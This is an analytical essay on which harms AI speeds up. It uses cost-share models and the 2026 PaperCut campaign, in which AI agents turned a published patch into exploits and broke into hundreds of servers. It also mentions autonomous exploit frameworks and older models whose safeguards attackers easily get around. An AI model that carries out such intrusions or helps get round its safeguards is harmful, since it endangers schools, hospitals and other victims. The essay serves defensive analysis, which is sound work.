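# Which harms AI speeds up, and how limits on information and physical inputs decide it

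## What limits an attack and what limits a defense

Artificial intelligence (AI) supplies knowledge and skilled thinking at prices that fall every year. Large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, explain technical papers, write software and do long stretches of office work for honest users and criminals alike. Much of the worry about their misuse is about hacking, biological and chemical weapons, disinformation and financial fraud. But the people who patch computers, develop vaccines and check payments can use the same models. If AI makes knowledge cheap for everyone, why would it speed up some of these harms and hardly change others?

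Knowledge is one of several inputs, and its share of the work differs between kinds of attack, and between an attack and the defense against it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025), a study of companies with weak computer security, notes that a cyberattack needs only a laptop, whereas a new biological weapon requires access to a laboratory and a radiological weapon requires radioactive material. Making knowledge easier to get therefore removes a larger part of the work of a cyberattack than of building either weapon.

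### The offense-defense balance

In the study of war, the offense-defense balance is, informally, the relative ease of attacking and defending. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, quote the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones, who measures it in dollars. If a state must invest $3 million to defeat a state that invests $1 million in its defense, the balance is 3:1. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define their ratio in terms of conquering territory. More generally, the balance is how much an attacker must spend to succeed, relative to what the defender spends to prevent it. A lower ratio means an easier attack.

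Using a single ratio means treating an attack as either a complete success or a failure. Garfinkel and Dafoe prefer a function that gives the attacker's expected degree of success for any level of investment by each side, and they show that the balance can move as both sides spend more. They also insist that a balance applies only to a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors, so "does AI favor the attacker?" has no general answer. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) argue in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* that a single AI system can favor offense in one field and defense in another. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) finds that even within computer security, the term "balance" is used to mean spending, extent of damage, vulnerability or difficulty, and suggests that an overall verdict would probably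 not be very useful.

### Three kinds of limit

Attackers and defenders need several inputs at once, and at any moment one input is usually the scarcest. That input is the binding limit, because adding more of the others changes little while it stays scarce.

A task is information-limited when it is mainly short of knowledge, skill that people can put into words, or hours of skilled thinking. For example, a householder may have all the tools to repair a boiler but not know which part has failed. A task is physically limited when it is mainly short of materials, equipment, manufacturing, or work on real objects or bodies. A bakery with one oven can sell only as many loaves as the oven bakes, and more recipes would not increase that number. A task is institutionally limited when it is held up by something like approval, trust, attention, or the time an organisation needs to install a fix. A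 family with drawings, money and a willing builder may still wait three months for permission to extend the kitchen.

Institutional limits often slow defenders. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks of release. A firm that takes a month to install an update stays exposed for that month, even if a model wrote the update in a minute. But defenders can also impose such limits on purpose. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) points out that they can require human approval before risky actions, slow down transfers and lock accounts, which delays an attacker no matter how fast the attacker can think.

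Physical limits are not permanent either. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, predicts in *AI in 2030* that the physical parts of scientific research will have advanced proportionally less than the digital parts by 2030. It also expects this gap to give people strong reasons, and more resources, to overcome the physical bottlenecks.

### Four kinds of information

How much AI helps someone obtain information depends heavily on the kind of information. Written knowledge, such as manuals, scientific papers and published code, is the easiest kind for AI to provide. A language model finds it, translates it and adapts it to the question. But anyone with a search engine and patience could already get much of it, so AI saves less effort than a fluent answer suggests.

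Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to write down and usually learned by practice or from a teacher, such as how dough feels when it has been kneaded enough. A model can describe that feel and may be able to judge a photograph of the dough, but it cannot do the practising for someone.

Another limit is hours of skilled thinking, which a person may lack even when all the relevant facts are available. Murphy and Stone argue that this shortage, more than any lack of vulnerable targets, has held down the number of cyberattacks. They cite earlier research in which turning a software flaw into a working means of attack took about three weeks on average. AI can ease this limit because one person can run many copies of a model at once, though the models are still an imperfect substitute for skilled people. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a listing of the group's findings, reports that the capacity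 to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, and also that none of six models it tested in November 2026 met its standard for an employee on real work tasks. An attacker who can tolerate many failed attempts may not need a model that meets that standard.

The last kind is knowledge of the particular target, such as which software a company runs and who signs its payments. For a defender, it is knowledge of the particular attacker, such as who has been probing the network and from where. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, and the uses it lists include research on a target organisation's infrastructure and staff. AI makes the public part of such knowledge much easier to collect. The attacker still has to get past the target's security to read the private part,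 which a defender who keeps good records already has.

### Uplift

Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much better the same people perform with AI than without it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines it as performance with AI divided by performance without it, so 1 means no help and 5 means a fivefold gain. This ratio breaks down in the most worrying case, a beginner who could not do the task at all without AI. Because the beginner's performance without AI is zero, the uplift is infinite whether AI raises the chance of success to one in a thousand or to near certainty.

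*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word presumes an improvement that the evidence does not always support. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls the notion poorly defined and reports that volunteers without AI completed most of the test procedure. If people can already do a task without AI, a lack of skill is not what limits them, and a trial built on that task can show little about AI's effect.

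Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish two kinds of uplift. Capability uplift lets people carry out attacks that were beyond them, and it matters most where missing knowledge was the main limit. Throughput uplift lets attackers do what they could already do, faster and at larger scale, and it matters most where the main limit was skilled workers' time.

### A cost-share calculation

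A simple calculation shows how much the mix of inputs matters. The shares in it are invented, so it illustrates a mechanism and is not an empirical estimate.

Set the original cost of a task at 1. Let *s* be the share of that cost that goes on information, which leaves 1 − *s* for everything else. If AI makes information *k* times cheaper and leaves the rest alone, the information part shrinks to *s*/*k* and the whole task now costs *s*/*k* + 1 − *s*. The task has become cheaper by a factor of

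1 / (*s*/*k* + 1 − *s*).

Suppose an attacker and a defender buy the same AI at the same price, and it makes information 10 times cheaper (*k* = 10). If an attack costs $100, of which $90 is information (*s* = 0.9), the $90 falls to $9 and the total falls to $19, about 5.3 times less. If a defense also costs $100 but only $20 of that is information (*s* = 0.2), the $20 falls to $2 and the total falls to $82, about 1.2 times less. Even if information became free, the attack would still cost $10 and the defense $80, so the attack could get at most 10 times cheaper and the defense at most 1.25 times cheaper.

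| Information share of cost (*s*) | Gain if information is 10 times cheaper | Gain if 100 times cheaper | Gain if free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

If information becomes ten times cheaper, the attack in the top two rows that is 99% information gains less than twice as much as the one that is 90% information. If information becomes free, it gains ten times as much. The cheaper AI makes information, the more an attack's gain depends on the exact size of the small share that isn't information, which few people have had reason to measure.

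The same figures change the balance. If it starts at Lynn-Jones's 3:1, the attacker's $3 million falls to $570,000 and the defender's $1 million falls to $820,000, for a new balance of about 0.7:1. The shares could also be reversed, with smugglers who spend mostly on boats and fuel and customs officers who spend mostly on reading cargo records. The smugglers' $3 million would then fall only to $2.46 million and the officers' $1 million to $190,000, for a balance of about 13:1. The change favors the side that spends the larger share of its money on information, whether it is attacking or defending.

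A tenfold fall is not an extreme estimate for the cost of the same machine performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the cost of a correct answer fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on one mathematics test and 3.23 a year on another. But a single *k* is too simple, because the four kinds of information do not become cheaper at the same rate. If $60 of the attacker's $90 information cost falls tenfold, and the other $30, spent on tacit skill and knowledge of the target, only halves, the attack costs $6 + $15 + $10 = $31. The gain drops from 5.3 times to 3.2 times.

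This formula is Amdahl's law, from computer science. Amdahl (1967) argued against machines built from many processors because some of the work, the housekeeping of data, appeared to run only in sequence. Housekeeping had taken about 40% of executed instructions for a decade, and Amdahl estimated that even half that share would limit the gain to five to seven times. His paper contains no equations, but Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, gives the usual one, in which the part that stays slow limits the total gain. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the law to people who work with AI. The slow part is then the novel part of a job, which still needs human thought. Real gains can be smaller than the law allows. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) reports that teams of AI agents sped up by much less than Amdahl's bound, even on work that divided easily.

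### What the calculation leaves out

The first omission is the chance of success. An attack that costs $100 and works one time in ten costs $1,000 per success. If AI cuts the price to $19, each success costs $190. If AI also raises the odds to one in two, each success costs $38. But if defenders use AI to push the odds down to one in a hundred, each success costs $1,900, more than before AI. Speed also affects the odds, and *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* says it is hard to predict which side will gain more speed. Many tactics on both sides are already fast, and attackers often choose to go slowly to avoid setting off alarms.

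The formula also assumes that every part of the task must still happen. Economists have studied what follows if that is false. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model an economy of "weak links", tasks that cannot easily stand in for one another. If tasks with a share *s* of total cost become infinitely productive, output grows by a factor of

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)),

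where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how readily more of one task makes up for less of another. At σ = 1/2 this is the same ceiling as before, 1/(1 − *s*). Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so on that assumption unlimited free software would add only about 2% to output. But at σ = 1 or above the ceiling vanishes. For an attacker, substitution means a route around the expensive step: a thief who cannot open the safe may persuade the clerk to open it. The ceilings in the table hold only where no such route exists, and finding one is itself a thinking job that AI makes cheaper.

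People also do more of a task when it becomes easier, which Gustafson said Amdahl had overlooked. At Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, a machine with 1,024 processors ran three practical programs more than 1,000 times faster than a single processor would have. Between 0.4 and 0.8% of the work was sequential, so Amdahl's formula, which assumes a fixed problem size, allows a speedup of only about 110 to 200 times. The users had given the machine bigger problems, and the sequential part had not grown with them. Attackers can also take on more work. Murphy and Stone describe firms that have escaped attack because the expected takings did not cover the cost. When that cost falls fivefold, more targets become worth attacking. Much then depends on whether the part of the task that is not information must be repeated. An attacker buys one laptop for all the victims, while the defenders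 must install the fix on every machine.

When AI removes one limit, another takes its place. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) describes this in chip design, where AI agents can propose more variants than engineers and testing tools can check. As proposals increase, the number of accepted changes may fall. Attackers have the same problem if they steal more data than they can sort or sell, and so do defenders if they find more flaws than they can fix.

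Where the new limit sits matters as much as how tight it is. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) compares the economy to a car whose weakest parts limit its speed, even though other parts could withstand 300 miles an hour. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) infers from the same idea that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may hasten its dangers, since breaking one link can bring down the whole chain. Hospitals and power grids can fail this way, and so can attacks, most of which have several steps. Rodriguez and colleagues advise defenders to look for the step that is most demanding for the attacker, because an interruption there has the best chance of stopping the rest.

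## Known software flaws and the PaperCut break-ins of 2026

Large programs contain mistakes, and a few let an outsider read files or run commands on someone else's computer. Security specialists call these flaws, or vulnerabilities. Usually, a researcher discovers a flaw and privately tells the software's maker, who writes a fix, or patch, and publishes it with a notice that discloses the danger. Everyone who runs the software then has to install the patch, because it protects only the machines that have it. The patch gap is the time between a patch's publication and its installation.

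Criminals or spies sometimes exploit a flaw before a patch is public. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, calls such a flaw a "zero-day". AI now helps people find new flaws too, but attackers rarely need them. British officials found nothing novel in the AI-assisted attacks they saw that autumn, according to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026). The victims could have patched the weaknesses earlier, and most still could.

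### Why a fix helps attackers too

A fix usually changes little besides the faulty part of a program, so anyone who compares the old and new versions can see roughly where the flaw was. Any copy that hasn't been updated still has that flaw. Faisal (2026), in *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits*, adds that known flaws come with release notes and published research. Software makers could write vaguer release notes, but attackers could still compare the versions. Holding back the fix would be worse, since it would leave every customer open to anyone who found the flaw independently.

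Someone who has located the flaw must still write an exploit, a program that uses it reliably on real machines. This takes hours of skilled thinking, and earlier research that Murphy and Stone cite found that it took about three weeks on average. Those weeks gave slow organisations some time to install the fix.

### The PaperCut campaign

PaperCut makes software that schools, libraries and offices use to manage and charge for printing. On 27 August 2026 it published a security notice about PaperCut NG and MF, the versions that customers run on their own servers. GreyNoise, a company that studies attackers through a worldwide network of sensors, reconstructed what happened next.

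On the afternoon of 31 August an attacker, probably Russian-speaking, opened an empty workspace and downloaded the notice and the versions of the software from before and after the fix. The attacker used AI to write and test exploits, broke into a first real victim, in Australia, just under four hours after starting, and gained full control of that victim's network about two hours later. The next morning hundreds of AI agents, models that use software tools and carry out many steps on their own, began the main campaign. They entered 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the afternoon of 2 September the attacker had broken into at least 440 servers, which GreyNoise traced to 395 named organisations in 48 countries.

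GreyNoise refers to a single "actor", which could be one person or a group. Somebody was supervising, at least at first, since the software stopped on the first afternoon to ask permission to continue. The agents ran on Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents, but the model came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Johnson describes DeepSeek's models as open-source and easy to get. The usual term is open-weight, which means that anyone can download, run and modify the model's files, and its maker cannot withdraw a copy that someone else is running.

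Breaking into a print server is only the beginning of a serious attack, and GreyNoise counted how far the attacker got with each one.

| Result | Servers | Share of all 440 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker entered the server | 440 | 100% |
| Attacker collected passwords or similar credentials | 280 | 64% |
| Attacker took deeper secrets from the system or network | 147 | 33% |
| Attacker gained full control of the network | 12 | 3% |

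The 3% in the last row is a poor estimate of how many networks would have withstood a determined attempt. Defenders may account for part of the figure, and in at least one case a commercial firewall stopped the attacker outright. But where the attacker gained full control, it took between 5 and 144 minutes, and only seven at one American high school. GreyNoise attributes the longer delays, some of several days, to the attacker's own inaction. It could not tell whether the attacker planned to sell the access or use it for theft or extortion.

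The agents also made mistakes. The attacker had told them to avoid 28 countries, starting with Russia and China, but GreyNoise counted 20 servers in eight of those countries, including nine in South Africa, five in Brazil and one in China. GreyNoise does not know why. The attacker could tolerate these mistakes because there were 420 other servers.

Nearly half the servers, 204, belonged to schools, universities and other educational bodies, which GreyNoise attributes mostly to who buys PaperCut. Many of the victims may not have been careless by the usual standard. The last break-ins came six days after the notice, so a firm with a two-week limit for installing updates could have met it and still had its server broken into. Most businesses in the British survey that Murphy and Stone cite had no such limit.

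### How long attackers take

Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, publishes the best-known measure of attackers' speed, which is the average time between the release of a patch and the first known exploitation of the flaw it fixes. SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google's Mandiant* gives the earlier figures, and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the last two.

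| Period | Average days from patch to exploitation |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 |
| 2021–22 | 32 |
| 2023 | 5 |
| 2024 | −1 |
| 2025 (estimate) | −7 |

A negative number means that exploitation began, on average, before a patch existed. The series is a weak guide to known flaws because it mixes them with zero-days. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that 97 of the 138 exploited flaws that Mandiant studied for 2023 were zero-days. Suppose attackers exploit zero-days 10 days before the patch and known flaws 40 days after it. If seven flaws in ten are zero-days, the average is 5 days. If nine in ten are, it drops to −5, even though attackers exploit each kind of flaw no sooner than before. Mandiant did find that attackers were also exploiting known flaws sooner, but it is impossible to tell from the average alone how much of the fall that explains.

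AI agents cannot explain most of it either. The average fell below zero in 2024, before attackers commonly used them. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, draws on more than 500,000 hours of Mandiant's investigations and does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI. Criminals had found ways to save time without AI, by organising better. In 2022 a gang that broke into a network typically took more than eight hours to hand it over to a second gang. By 2025 the median was 22 seconds, because the first gang had begun installing the second gang's tools during the break-in.

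Defenders are much slower. The British survey describes only what firms intend to do, and their actual performance may be worse. GreyNoise lists two flaws catalogued in 2021 among the attacker's routes to full control in the PaperCut campaign, and some victims had left them open for more than four years. Cutting the time an attacker needs from three weeks to four hours adds little danger for organisations like these, but much more for one that patches in ten days, which used to be quick enough.

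### The autumn of 2026

In November, Google reported a tool that automated the same work, which suggests that the PaperCut break-ins were not just the work of one unusually capable attacker. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reports that the tool ran with no human in the loop, and Arghire (2026), in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, reports that attackers used it against real targets. In Faisal's account, Google's researchers found it on an attacker's exposed server. The tool watched popular web applications for security updates, worked out what each update repaired, wrote an exploit and launched it. The release of a fix can therefore set off an attack by such a tool, whereas in the PaperCut campaign a person chose the product and gave permission to continue.

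A week later the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises British organisations on computer security, reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. According to the NCSC's explanation, quoted in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", software originally written for security teams to test their own defenses, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. These frameworks search faster and more thoroughly than people working without them, learn from failures at once and cost little to run. The NCSC named Artex as the most prominent. It was reportedly used in a breach of the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

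Attackers do not need much skill either. Johnson reports that at a security conference in November, Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker picked the target and asked the model for a way in, without saying where or how to look. After 90 minutes the agent had found a flaw and exploited it. Loui said that the models in such attacks are often old ones whose safeguards are easy to get around. This is close to what Rodriguez and colleagues call capability uplift, since a person who can give only crude instructions may not have been able to do the job alone. PaperCut looks more like throughput uplift, because the attacker had run earlier campaigns and kept a library of publicly available tools, and AI added speed and the equivalent of hundreds of extra workers.

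The NCSC's claim of a rise is harder to assess than either case, because the press accounts give no count of incidents. Three weeks earlier, Martin (2026) had reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts saw a surge in newly discovered flaws without a matching rise in exploitation. Both statements can be true if attackers were mostly using AI on old weaknesses and were not yet exploiting the new ones. The reported rise may also reflect victims becoming better at recognising AI-assisted attacks. Even so, the NCSC's account fits with GreyNoise's and Google's, which rest on direct observation of attackers' machines.

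### Why defenders do not speed up as much

Defenders can also use AI to read a security notice, list the affected machines and draft a test plan in minutes. The rest of the job is slower, because someone has to check that the update works with other programs, agree on a time when the machine can stop, install the update, restart the machine and check that everything still runs. A hospital, for example, cannot restart its patient records system whenever a fix comes out.

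A small calculation with invented numbers shows the effect. An organisation is exposed for as long as its patching takes longer than the attacker's work:

exposure = time to patch − time to exploit.

Suppose the attacker needs 21 days, all of it thinking, and the defender needs 30 days, of which 3 are thinking and 27 are testing, waiting and installing. The organisation is then exposed for 9 days. If AI makes thinking ten times faster for both sides, the attacker needs 2.1 days and the defender 27.3, so the exposure grows to 25.2 days, nearly three times as long.

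Organisations could shorten the 27 days by testing updates less, but updates sometimes break things. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals around the world. In mid-November 2026 outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, among others. Johnson writes that outages worrying American policymakers at the time appeared to come partly from widespread patching of flaws that AI had found. The strongest evidence concerns the National Security Agency. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the US director of national intelligence blamed the agency's outage on such patching. Microsoft said that its outage did not stem from AI, and neither the government nor the companies saw evidence that the failures were connected. Hurried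 patching probably caused some of that month's outages, but nobody has shown that it caused most of them.

Organisations also have more fixes to install. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had received more than a thousand fixes in a month. One installation can deliver many fixes, so the work does not grow in proportion to their number. But more frequent updates require more tests and restarts, often by the same two or three people.

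Some machines never get a fix because their makers stop supporting them while factories and clinics go on using them for years. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports the NCSC's warning that some of this older technology may no longer be viable if its owners cannot secure it. The owner then has to buy and install a replacement. This is a physical limit, because giving the security team a better AI model does not make the new equipment arrive any sooner.

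Attackers have handed whole campaigns to AI agents, but defenders may not yet be able to do the same with their own work. The NCSC's David Chismon expects AI to help attackers more, at least in the short term, because autonomous defensive systems are not yet mature enough to rely on. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* also argues that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. A large part of the difference is that mistakes do more harm to defenders. The PaperCut agents broke into 20 servers they had been instructed to leave alone, and the campaign carried on. If a hospital's agent wrongly shut down 20 servers, the hospital would probably switch the agent off.

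The problem is worst in what Murphy and Stone call "trailing-edge organizations", firms that depend on old software, have few security staff and struggle to patch quickly. Some are simply slow, but others may have good reason to wait. Suppose a firm waits two weeks before installing an update, so that other customers discover any faults first. If waiting avoids a 1% chance of an outage costing $50,000, it saves $500 on average. If the chance of a break-in during those two weeks is one in 2,000, and a break-in costs $500,000, waiting costs $250 on average, so the firm does well to wait. But if cheaper attacks make a break-in four times as likely, waiting costs $1,000, more than it saves. Murphy and Stone expect such an increase, and they argue that these firms cannot catch up merely by copying today's best defenders, because exploits will arrive sooner than those defenders are used to.

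### The case for ordinary precautions

According to Martin, the NCSC holds that standard good practice would stop almost all of the attacks it has observed. The frameworks also leave traces that a defender can spot, because an agent tries every possible entry point in quick succession, although the NCSC adds that future versions may be stealthier.

Much of this advice, which organisations have ignored for decades, does not depend on speed. Many organisations lack the time and staff to patch within a few days, but they can decide months in advance not to expose a print server to the whole internet, to put it behind a firewall, and to give it no more authority over the network than printing requires. GreyNoise's evidence supports this. The attacker's routes to full control included print servers that ran with an administrator's authority over the whole network, and flaws whose fixes had been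 available since 2021. Organisations could have fixed both weaknesses before PaperCut's notice, rather than in the four days after it.

The NCSC also recommends automatic updates where possible, and patching internet-facing systems first. Automatic updates remove most of the delay in patching but cause more outages like those of July 2024. That is probably a good trade for a school with one technician, because a day without printing does much less harm than a network break-in. A power station operator might reasonably decide otherwise.

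### What holds each side back

Until recently, an attacker exploiting a newly patched flaw was information-limited. The fix was public and the targets were on the internet, but turning the fix into a working attack took a skilled person weeks. AI has loosened that limit more than any other in this kind of attack. The PaperCut attacker seems to have been limited instead by the work of following up, since hundreds of servers were open to them but they took full control of only 12 networks. That limit may not last, because sorting through victims is also largely thinking work. The number of exposed servers is a firmer limit, and defenders control it.

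Defenders rarely lack information about known flaws, since the software's maker has already written the fix and told them to install it. Institutional limits mostly hold them back, such as the need for testing, the need for permission to stop a machine, and a shortage of staff. For unsupported equipment, the limits are physical. Cheap AI eases these limits only slightly.

This need not be permanent. RUSI, a British defense research institute, notes that easy-to-use hacking tools caused similar alarm in the 2000s, then became standard for both attackers and defenders. It says the danger is greatest before defenders adapt. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does wide damage but also clears the undergrowth. Both comparisons assume that organizations eventually replace their old systems. How long that takes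 depends mainly on budgets and replacement schedules, which can run to ten years or more in a school or hospital.

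## Unknown software flaws and who finds them first

Attackers and defenders find unknown flaws in the same way, by searching a program's code for mistakes, which takes skilled people or good AI models. A defender who finds a flaw reports it to the software's maker, while an attacker keeps it secret and uses it until someone else finds it too. In the meantime no patch exists, so even an organisation that installs every update on the day of its release is exposed.

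Attackers and defenders both now use AI to search for software flaws. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group described a criminal group that had used a model to develop an exploit for a previously unreported flaw. SiliconANGLE (2026) calls this the first confirmed case of its kind. The flaw let an intruder get around the second login step in a popular tool for managing computers, and the group planned to use it on many victims at once. Google told the tool's maker, which issued a patch in time, though the criminals' own errors had probably already spoiled the plan. The case doesn't show whether defenders will catch such flaws in time more or less often as both sides' tools improve.

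### Why more searching helps attackers first

Garfinkel and Dafoe compare a defender's search for software flaws to building a wall along a border. A wall along half the border is nearly useless because the enemy can walk around it, so the second half adds far more protection than the first. Similarly, when attacker and defender have both searched only a little, each has found a few of many flaws, and rarely the same ones, so the defender knows of almost none of the flaws the attacker has found. When both have searched almost everywhere, the defender has already found nearly all the flaws the attacker finds.

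In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model a program has *N* flaws, the attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*. The number that only the attacker knows is then, on average,

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*.

Suppose a program has ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender each find the same number, independently and at random. If each finds one, the attacker knows of 0.9 flaws, on average, that the defender has missed. That average rises to 2.5 if each finds five, then falls to 0.9 if each finds nine and to zero if each finds all ten. More searching by both sides therefore favors offense at first and defense later, a pattern that "How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?" calls OD-scaling.

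An earlier argument by the security researcher Eric Rescorla fits the first half of this pattern. When a defender finds a flaw, he argued, an attacker has probably not found the same one, so fixing it takes little away from attackers. Garfinkel and Dafoe agree that this holds at low levels of effort, but they expect better tools to favor defense decisively if defenders ever find the large majority of flaws in their systems, faster than new ones appear. They consider the short-term effect of automated searching ambiguous.

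### An example with ten flaws

One good flaw can be enough for an attacker, so the chance of having at least one matters more than the average number. Suppose again that a program has ten flaws and each side finds each flaw with probability *p*, but only a share *f* of the flaws the defender finds get fixed. This *f* is an addition to Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, in which a flaw stops being useful to the attacker as soon as the defender finds it.

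The attacker can use a particular flaw after finding it, which has probability *p*, unless the defender has both found and fixed it, which has probability *fp*. The chance that the attacker holds at least one usable flaw is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *fp*))^10.

| Share of finds fixed (*f*) | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.9 | *p* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 94% | 61% | 9% |
| 0.9 | 61% | 96% | 85% | 68% |
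| 0.6 | 63% | 99% | 99% | 99% |

If the defender fixes every flaw it finds, the attacker's chance rises to 94% and then falls to 9% as searching improves, a pattern that Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument suggests. If the defender fixes only six in ten, the attacker's chance rises to 99% and stays there. Even if the defender fixes nine in ten, the attacker still has a 68% chance when searching is near-perfect, because one or two known flaws usually remain unfixed.

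The attacker's chance peaks at *p* = 1/(2*f*), which is 0.5 when the defender fixes everything and about 0.83 when the defender fixes 60%. When the defender fixes half or less, there is no peak, so every improvement in a search tool that both sides use helps the attacker.

The example makes several assumptions that don't hold for real software. It assumes that both sides search equally well, that what one finds has no bearing on what the other finds, and that all ten flaws are equally easy to find and equally useful. It also assumes that a fix protects everyone as soon as it exists, which ignores the patch gap. If both sides used the same model and it led them to exactly the same flaws, a defender who fixed them all would leave the attacker with none, whatever the value of *p*. Garfinkel and Dafoe also find that overlap favors the defender, and they think the flaws found by highly optimized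 tools may overlap more than those found by human searchers.

Like the original model, this one also assumes that no new flaws appear, but developers keep writing new code with new mistakes. Suppose they add five flaws a month. If defenders find and fix 90% of the existing flaws each month, the total settles at between five and six. If they still find 90% but fix only a tenth of those, they fix 9% a month and the total climbs to about 56. AI may also raise the number of new flaws. Lohn (2025), in *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, thinks AI will almost certainly increase the amount of code that defenders have to protect.

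### What Google counted in 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (September 2026) has the best public figures on the pace of discovery. Mascellino's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports the main results.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Newly disclosed flaws per month | 5,045 (January 2026) | 10,740 (August 2026) |
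| Flaws that attackers exploited, per month | 10.5 (2025) | 18 (January to August 2026) |
| Of these, zero-days | 8 (2025) | 11 (January to August 2026) |

Disclosures doubled in seven months. They would eventually fall if searchers were running out of flaws to find, so software as a whole is probably still far from the point where Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defense to gain. Part of the increase comes from some open-source projects now assigning catalogue numbers to flaws automatically, as Antipov (2026) notes in *ИИ меняет поиск уязвимостей*, an article in Russian on the same study. About 5,000 of the year's entries mentioned the Linux kernel, and Google saw no attacker use any of them as a zero-day. Those entries average about 600 a month over eight months, too few to explain most of the doubling unless almost all of them came at once. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are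 rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports that the flaws Google rates as high-risk also rose, from 131 in January to 350 in August, though they were still only 3% of the total.

Zero-days are the closest thing in the table to the unknown flaws in the model, and they increased much less than disclosures did. The rise may not be a trend. August alone had 22, and without it the average for 2026 would be between nine and ten a month, barely above the previous year's. But Google can count a zero-day only after someone has caught an attacker using it, so the figures leave out any flaw that an attacker has found with AI and is saving for a valuable target.

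Half of the flaws that Google thinks people found with AI allowed remote code execution (an outsider running commands on the machine over a network), compared with 26% of the rest. Google attributes this difference largely to researchers pointing AI agents at critical software instead of scanning everything. People searching the same software without AI might also have found more dangerous flaws, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that AI is better at finding them. Google adds that public records undercount flaws found with AI, since many people do not mention how they found a flaw.

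Even when defenders find a flaw first, disclosing it can endanger customers who haven't installed the patch. An AI agent called Hacktron made one of these finds on its own, discovering a flaw in BeyondTrust's software for controlling computers remotely. BeyondTrust released a fix in early February. Within four days of the public notice, one group of attackers was exploiting the flaw, and within seven days five more groups were too. Google suspects that most of the year's growth in exploitation came from attacks like these, on disclosed flaws that customers hadn't yet patched.

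*State of Exploitation 1H 2026*, by VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers use, shows little change in how many flaws are exploited soon after publication. Attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, compared with 194 in the same period of 2025 and 196 in 2024. According to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs*, attackers were no more or less likely to exploit flaws found by AI than other flaws. VulnCheck's researcher Patrick Garrity concludes, in Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*, that advanced models are more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find its flaws first. He may be right, but the figures would look the same if attackers still had plenty of old flaws to use, as the PaperCut attacker did.

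### Anthropic's search of open-source software

Defenders can search for unknown flaws while attackers are still using old ones. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic began Project Glasswing, in which it and selected partners use its models to find flaws in important software. The main model at the start was Claude Mythos Preview, which can find unknown flaws and write exploits for them without human help. Anthropic does much of its own searching in open-source software, which anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. Its public dashboard gives these totals for 2 November (Anthropic, 2026).

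| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed, mostly by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real in that review | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
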